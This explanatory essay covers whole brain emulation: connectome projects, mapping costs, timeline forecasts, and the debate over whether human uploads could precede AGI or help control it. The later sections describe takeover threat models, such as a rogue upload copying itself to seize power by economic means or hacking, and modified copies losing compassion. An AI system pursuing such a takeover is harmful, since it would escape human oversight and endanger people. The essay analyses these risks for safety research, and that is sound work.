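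Eon then published a technical account that, according to Carboncopies, presented the work as a way to explore how much of a brain's behaviour its wiring alone can capture. That is a much smaller claim than having uploaded a fly. Carboncopies agreed that the question was reasonable to explore and called the demonstration "a minimal test" of it. The limited evidence that the wiring matters comes from the 2024 experiments on feeding and grooming, and the video adds little.

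Another experiment from 2026 shows that a lifelike walk proves little. Neuroscientists connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body with six legs, 42 actuators to move them and 148 sensors. They assigned the sensor readings to the worm's sensory neurons at random and left the worm's synapses unchanged. Then they trained an artificial neural network, by trial and error, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons. The trained network had done all the learning, and the researchers concluded that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's connectome.

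Eon's fly used ready-made routines to walk and the chimera used a trained network, so the connectome did not produce the walking in either case. Carboncopies would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. That is the right test for a technology meant to copy how a brain works, but nobody can run it yet because no one has recorded nearly all of any animal's neurons at once.

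### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The costs below come from Schons, a physician who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The last column assumes that software will soon do almost all the proofreading.

| Animal | Neurons | Cost per neuron mapped | Projected cost of a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | $16,500 (1986) | already mapped |
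| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about $100 | a few hundred thousand dollars |
| Mouse | 70 million | about $1,000 for proofreading alone | a few hundred million dollars for the first |
| Human | 86 billion | no whole-brain project yet | about $100 billion for the first |

To map a human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

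Proofreading is the main expense. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and proofreading it $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that a mouse map could be done in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google tracing tool that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Another is a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. But a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours to proofread. If that is typical, an eightyfold saving would reduce it to half an hour, and 70 million neurons would still take about 17,500 person-years. The $100 million figure therefore depends on tools that cut proofreading by considerably more than eightyfold.

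Large computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, taking ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time. The team had no map of the brain's wiring, so they inferred it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, though MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real one has. The simulation is not an emulation of the man who was scanned, because an MRI scan does not capture his memories.

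### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscope images show where a synapse is but very little about the molecules in it. Those molecules, including receptors and ion channels, help determine how strong the synapse is and how readily the cell fires. In small animals, researchers can partly make up for this by recording the neurons' activity before they slice the brain. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same brain, in a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain this way soon. For a human, researchers would have to work out what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry alone, which Schons calls speculative.

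Expansion microscopy may supply more of the chemistry. Researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells, expanding the tissue to as much as twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out synapses, and dyes can mark particular proteins. This answers part of the objection, but nobody knows how many kinds of molecule an emulation would need. Schons concedes that the number could be in the hundreds.

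Learning is a harder problem. In Shiu and colleagues' equations, the strength of each connection never changes, so their fly would respond to its thousandth taste of sugar as it did to its first. Some other models include limited forms of plasticity, but Schons knows of none that combines it with accurate wiring, realistic activity and the effects of hormones. A brain map shows the synapses at the moment of death, but not the rules by which they were changing. To find those rules, researchers would have to watch the same neurons over days or years, and recordings of large numbers of neurons usually last minutes or hours. An upload that could not learn would keep falling further behind AI, however fast it ran.

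Even an emulation that learned might not reproduce a particular person. Schons expects the first ones to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. Pooling works fairly well for flies, whose strong connections are much the same from one fly to the next. But Dorkenwald and colleagues note that the mushroom body, which flies need in order to learn smells, varies a lot between individuals. If the same is true of people, pooled data would be least accurate for the parts of the brain that hold a person's memories. A generic human emulation could still be useful to scientists and perhaps to employers, but it would not help readers of Moravec who wanted to go on existing themselves.

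### When could it happen?

The most widely quoted date for human emulation is 2064. It comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), though some papers credit it to the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs a good enough scanner, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model, enough computing power, and a project able to pay for the computing. He gave each requirement a range of possible values, then ran the model 100,000 times, drawing from the ranges at random and noting when the last requirement was met. Of the runs that succeeded, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080, with only 2.4 per cent before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became powerful enough.

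An earlier version of the model, using different data on computer prices, had given 2059. Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that it made the cost of computing level off too soon, at a floor it would approach by about 2040. A more basic difficulty, which Sandberg acknowledged, is that the ranges were his own guesses, and he advised taking the results "with a great deal of salt". Computing power arrived last in 56 per cent of his runs and neuroscience in 35 per cent. The small animals so far suggest that neuroscience will arrive later than computing power, since cheap computers can run as many neurons as a worm or a fly has, but neither animal has been emulated. Neuroscience was also the requirement Sandberg found hardest to estimate.

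In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) judged success by 2063 to be the most likely outcome. They thought the biggest technical uncertainty was whether anyone could build tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain. They were right to focus on this, because recording living neurons is still the step with no clear route to human scale.

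Schons offers an earlier date. He thinks a convincing emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse arriving ten years later and the human 20 to 50 years later, which could push human emulation to the late 2090s. He also assumes that mapping will get cheaper, since he estimates that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

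Schons's late 2040s and Sandberg's 2064 are more compatible than they look. Sandberg's date is the middle of his range, whereas Schons's is the early end of his, and 2064 falls well within Schons's margins. The forecasts also concern different things, because Schons's is for a generic emulation. He gives no date for a copy of a particular person, which he considers even more speculative. He also expects AI to speed up the whole process less than it speeds up parts of it, because much of the work consists of handling brain tissue, which involves chemistry that can't be hurried.

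## Whether emulations could come before AI or make it safer, 2010 to 2026

Moravec wanted uploads so that people could keep up with machines, and Hanson expected uploads to take people's jobs. Researchers who worry about AI safety have been interested in uploads because they fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, will arrive before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. Developers could copy and speed up an upload much as they could an AGI, but the upload would start with a human's values.

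### The case for uploads first

Salamon and Shulman did not expect uploads to replace AGI, since uploaded researchers could design one too, and faster than other people. But they argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an early talk that Anna Salamon delivered, that AGI would probably be more likely to turn out well if uploads came first, largely because uploads would have more time. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as Salamon said the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its uploads run at 1,000 times human speed, they have 4,000 years to work on safety before the rival catches up. An AI experiment that takes a second would seem to them to last about 17 minutes, which would make it easier to watch. Project staff could also test an uploaded researcher, restore her from a saved copy and test her again until they knew how she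 would behave in a given role, though Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, added that uploads would be easier to vet than an AGI, because psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. He thought a bad upload would also be less dangerous, since the world already contained seven billion minds of human ability and none had managed to take it over. But the same abilities that would make uploads useful for safety would make a bad one dangerous. Unlike any of those seven billion people, an upload could make a million copies of itself, and Salamon and Shulman had warned that a single upload's copies might take over by economic means or by hacking.

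### Davidad's plan

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue in which he and Sandberg took part, explains his reasoning. He argues that people react too quickly for the neurons involved to rely on chemicals drifting much further than across a synapse. The rest of the signalling must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane. This means a scan can ignore most of what is inside a cell, including the chemical marks on its DNA.

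An emulation would have to account for the proteins in each neuron's membrane, which turn chemical signals into electrical ones and start and end each pulse. Dalrymple guessed that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter, and a scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed all over every neuron. Chemists would need to attach a distinguishable fluorescent label to each kind, or wash out one set of labels and apply the next without ruining the tissue. He put the chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle at about 70 per cent, and the chance for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at 30 per cent.

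He also estimated the cost of the microscopes needed to image a human central nervous system. Expanded elevenfold in each direction, it would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging it in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If the size of a synapse and the shape of its cell turned out to reveal which proteins were present, much faster X-ray machines could image it for about $3 billion.

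A reader of the dialogue noticed a gap in the argument from reaction times. The argument covers three-second thoughts, but most of what people care about takes longer than five minutes and may depend on synapses changing. One participant recalled Dalrymple saying that his upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories.

### Would brain research produce AI first?

Bostrom (2014) warned in *Superintelligence* that even a well-funded push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without copying anyone's brain closely enough to be an emulation. Such an AI would be as hard to understand as a brain but would lack a particular person's compassion. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI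 before it produced even a "distorted human-ish mind".

Sandberg was less worried. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that he and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, concluded at a workshop that emulation research might not help AI much, because, as the roadmap had assumed, emulators can copy neurons without knowing what they compute. Steven Byrnes rejects that assumption in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He thinks emulators have to understand what the brain's parts are for to decide which details to leave out. He argues that anyone who understands that well enough to emulate a person can build a brain-like AGI sooner, using artificial components for whatever is still missing.

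The 2024 fly model provides some evidence for each side. It predicted feeding behaviour without its makers first having to work out the algorithm, but it leaves out learning, the part an AI company would most want to copy.

Some critics go further than Bostrom and argue that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they say, they will make partial emulations with some of a brain's capabilities, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes over weeks, or a mouse cortex that an AI company could enlarge and train. Researchers will also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. Training a component that works is much easier than training one that works as a human's does, so each substitute makes the model more capable without making it more human. Leaving out learning would avoid the danger, but the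 emulation would stay accurate to the person for perhaps thirty seconds, and language models are already about as useful as that. Secrecy might contain the results, but a single project with a large staff would have to maintain it for many years.

The record so far suggests that emulation research speeds up AI only slightly. Hardly any of the main advances in AI since 2012 came from neuroscience. If neuroscience nevertheless accounts for 3 per cent of AI's progress, and $100 million is 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, then spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about 18 hours. The critics fairly answer that emulation has not yet advanced far enough to produce anything AI developers would want to use. But AI companies are advancing quickly without the brain's methods, so findings from emulation would add little today. They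 would matter much more if governments had halted ordinary AI development, because emulation research could then undermine the ban.

Byrnes also distinguishes brain mapping from emulation. He thinks the cortex runs large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce drives, including social ones. A connectome of the cortex would mostly record what an animal has learned rather than how it learns, and neuroscientists have already studied the cortex intensively. The drive circuits are poorly mapped, and mapping them could help engineers give an AI something like compassion. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also complain that the largest maps of mammalian brain tissue leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Companies meanwhile train language models partly on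 people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This is a good reason to prefer mapping over other brain research, but not to expect uploads before AGI. Byrnes himself calls that outcome desirable but unrealistic. Researchers would also need years to interpret a map before it could guide anyone.

### The danger that remains after uploading

If uploads arrived first and behaved well, somebody would still build AGI afterwards. Bostrom called this a second transition and thought it might outweigh the benefits of emulation, since humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, lists reasons why the second might be gentler: uploads would already be fast and numerous, so AGI would be less far ahead of them, and whoever made the uploads would have a lead over everyone else. Overall, Bostrom concluded that emulation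 probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

Eth replied that AGI is the larger danger and has to be faced either way. If a team of fast, carefully chosen uploads could not make it safe, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. This argument is persuasive as long as the uploads remain the same people who were chosen, but there would be strong pressure to change them.

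A project could randomly alter many copies of an upload, keep those that did best on intelligence tests, and repeat, without understanding the brain. The tests would not measure kindness, so the winners might keep a desire for power and lose their compassion. Long gaps between rounds would give the improved copies time to look for ways to protect their values, but everyone with the technology would have to accept the delay. The plan also calls for uploading cautious researchers, but the first scans would attract people who tolerate high risks, and only someone untroubled by making damaged copies of herself would agree to the experiments.

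Without such changes, uploads might fall behind. At the workshop that Wiley describes, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, doubted that emulation could keep people level with AI, and compared the attempt to helping horses compete with cars. The comparison is a little unfair, because an emulation, unlike a horse, could be copied and run faster. But Eth, who favours uploads, also expects engineered AI to have greater potential, because its designers don't have to keep the brain's architecture.

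### How soon could AGI deliver an upload?

Uploads now look very unlikely to come before AGI. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. The remaining hope is that AGI could develop uploading quickly, and that uploads could then help people control the stronger systems that followed.

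A superintelligent AI could make proofreading almost free and design better experiments, but it would still have to wait for tissue to grow. To learn how neurons change over hours and days, its laboratories would grow human neurons in dishes, with each batch taking one to three months to mature, then stimulate them, preserve them and measure their molecules. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would require.

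The laboratories would next have to scan and emulate mice. If researchers later found that a scan had missed an important molecule, they could not scan the same brain again. Small errors could also matter a great deal. Antidepressants and sedatives make modest chemical changes that alter people's moods and memories, and an upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone permanently drugged.

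Only then would it make sense to scan a person. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, no matter how many machines are available. If engineers can make fast microscopes sharp enough, imaging the tissue within a year would take about 16,000 of them, and imaging it in three months would take four times as many. Most of these stages have to be done in sequence. The whole programme might take six months with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, but more than a year is more likely.

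Six months is better treated as a lower limit than a forecast. To check that an emulated mouse behaves normally after three months, for example, researchers need three months of observations from a living one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much less hopeful in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He considered uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but thought technical and social obstacles would probably keep it out of reach for the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrived. Even a one-year delay could defeat the purpose of uploading, because the AI that uploads were meant to supervise would keep improving while laboratories grew neurons.

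### What an hour of thought would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed model of a human brain needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second to run in real time, nearly all of them to update 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Most of those updates change nothing, since a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a pulse reached it could run with about 6 × 10^17 operations a second, even with learning included. About 5,000 H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) widely used for AI, could supply that.

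Memory is then the harder problem. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the emulation needs more than 40,000 of them. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the number to 20,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each GPU:

20,000 GPUs × $2 = $40,000 an hour.

If the emulation runs at one to five times human speed, an hour of its thought costs between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a skilled professional's work. The estimate assumes that engineers can delete the emulation's weak synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly without them, and an upload might not want to lose them. Keeping them would double the cost.

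The speed limit comes from the need to keep all the GPUs synchronized. Each step of the simulation covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, the GPUs have 20 microseconds to complete a step, and calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11. At ten times human speed they have only 10 microseconds, which is too few. Adding GPUs would help up to a point, because each would handle fewer neurons. But at 100 times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and back. Hanson's typical em, which runs at around 1,000 times human speed, is far out of reach on this hardware. So are Salamon and Shulman's 4,000 years, since a four-year lead at five times human speed amounts to 20 years.

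These figures assume today's chips at today's prices. If computing prices fell at the rates in the 2008 roadmap, the cost of an hour of emulated thought would drop to $200 in roughly six to fifteen years. But cheaper chips would help AI just as much, and 20,000 H100s can already run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

A compressed emulation might narrow the gap. Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities is 6,000 times lower than the figure for this emulation, so compression may save a great deal of computing. Engineers could train a smaller network to imitate the full emulation, which might work well for a few seconds of behaviour. To capture how a person's beliefs develop over a year, they might first have to run the full emulation through a year of experience. The smaller network would also be trained to imitate a human, and the reason for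 wanting an upload was to have something more trustworthy than that. In the dialogue about his plan, Dalrymple similarly said that an AI trained to predict brain activity might still behave differently from a brain in unfamiliar situations.

Price alone would not stop a government that believed its survival depended on a few trusted people. At $8,000 an hour, running an upload for a 2,000-hour working year would cost $16 million, less than governments pay for a fighter jet. But the government would need a reason to prefer uploads to living researchers with AI assistants, since the researchers cost far less and uploading a person means killing them.

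### If governments paused AI

Uploads make most sense if governments recognise the danger, stop AI development soon after AGI appears, and let existing systems work on emulation. The pause would have to last until uploads were ready. Suppose it has the same chance *h* of collapsing in any month, and uploads take *T* months to develop. Work done now that makes them available Δ months sooner matters only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before they were ready. The probability of that is approximately

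*h*Δe^(−*hT*),

which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). An AGI would redo most of today's research better and faster, so $100 million spent now might save only 0.3 months. With *T* at twelve months, the spending raises the chance of having uploads in time by at most 0.9 percentage points, and that is before allowing for the chance that no such pause ever happens.

The 0.3-month figure is a guess, and it depends on AGI already existing when the pause begins. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, human scientists would have to do the work at something like Schons's pace. Early funding might then save years instead of days, but the pause would have to last two decades or more. During that time, emulation laboratories would be studying how brains learn, and anyone who wanted to break the ban could use their findings.
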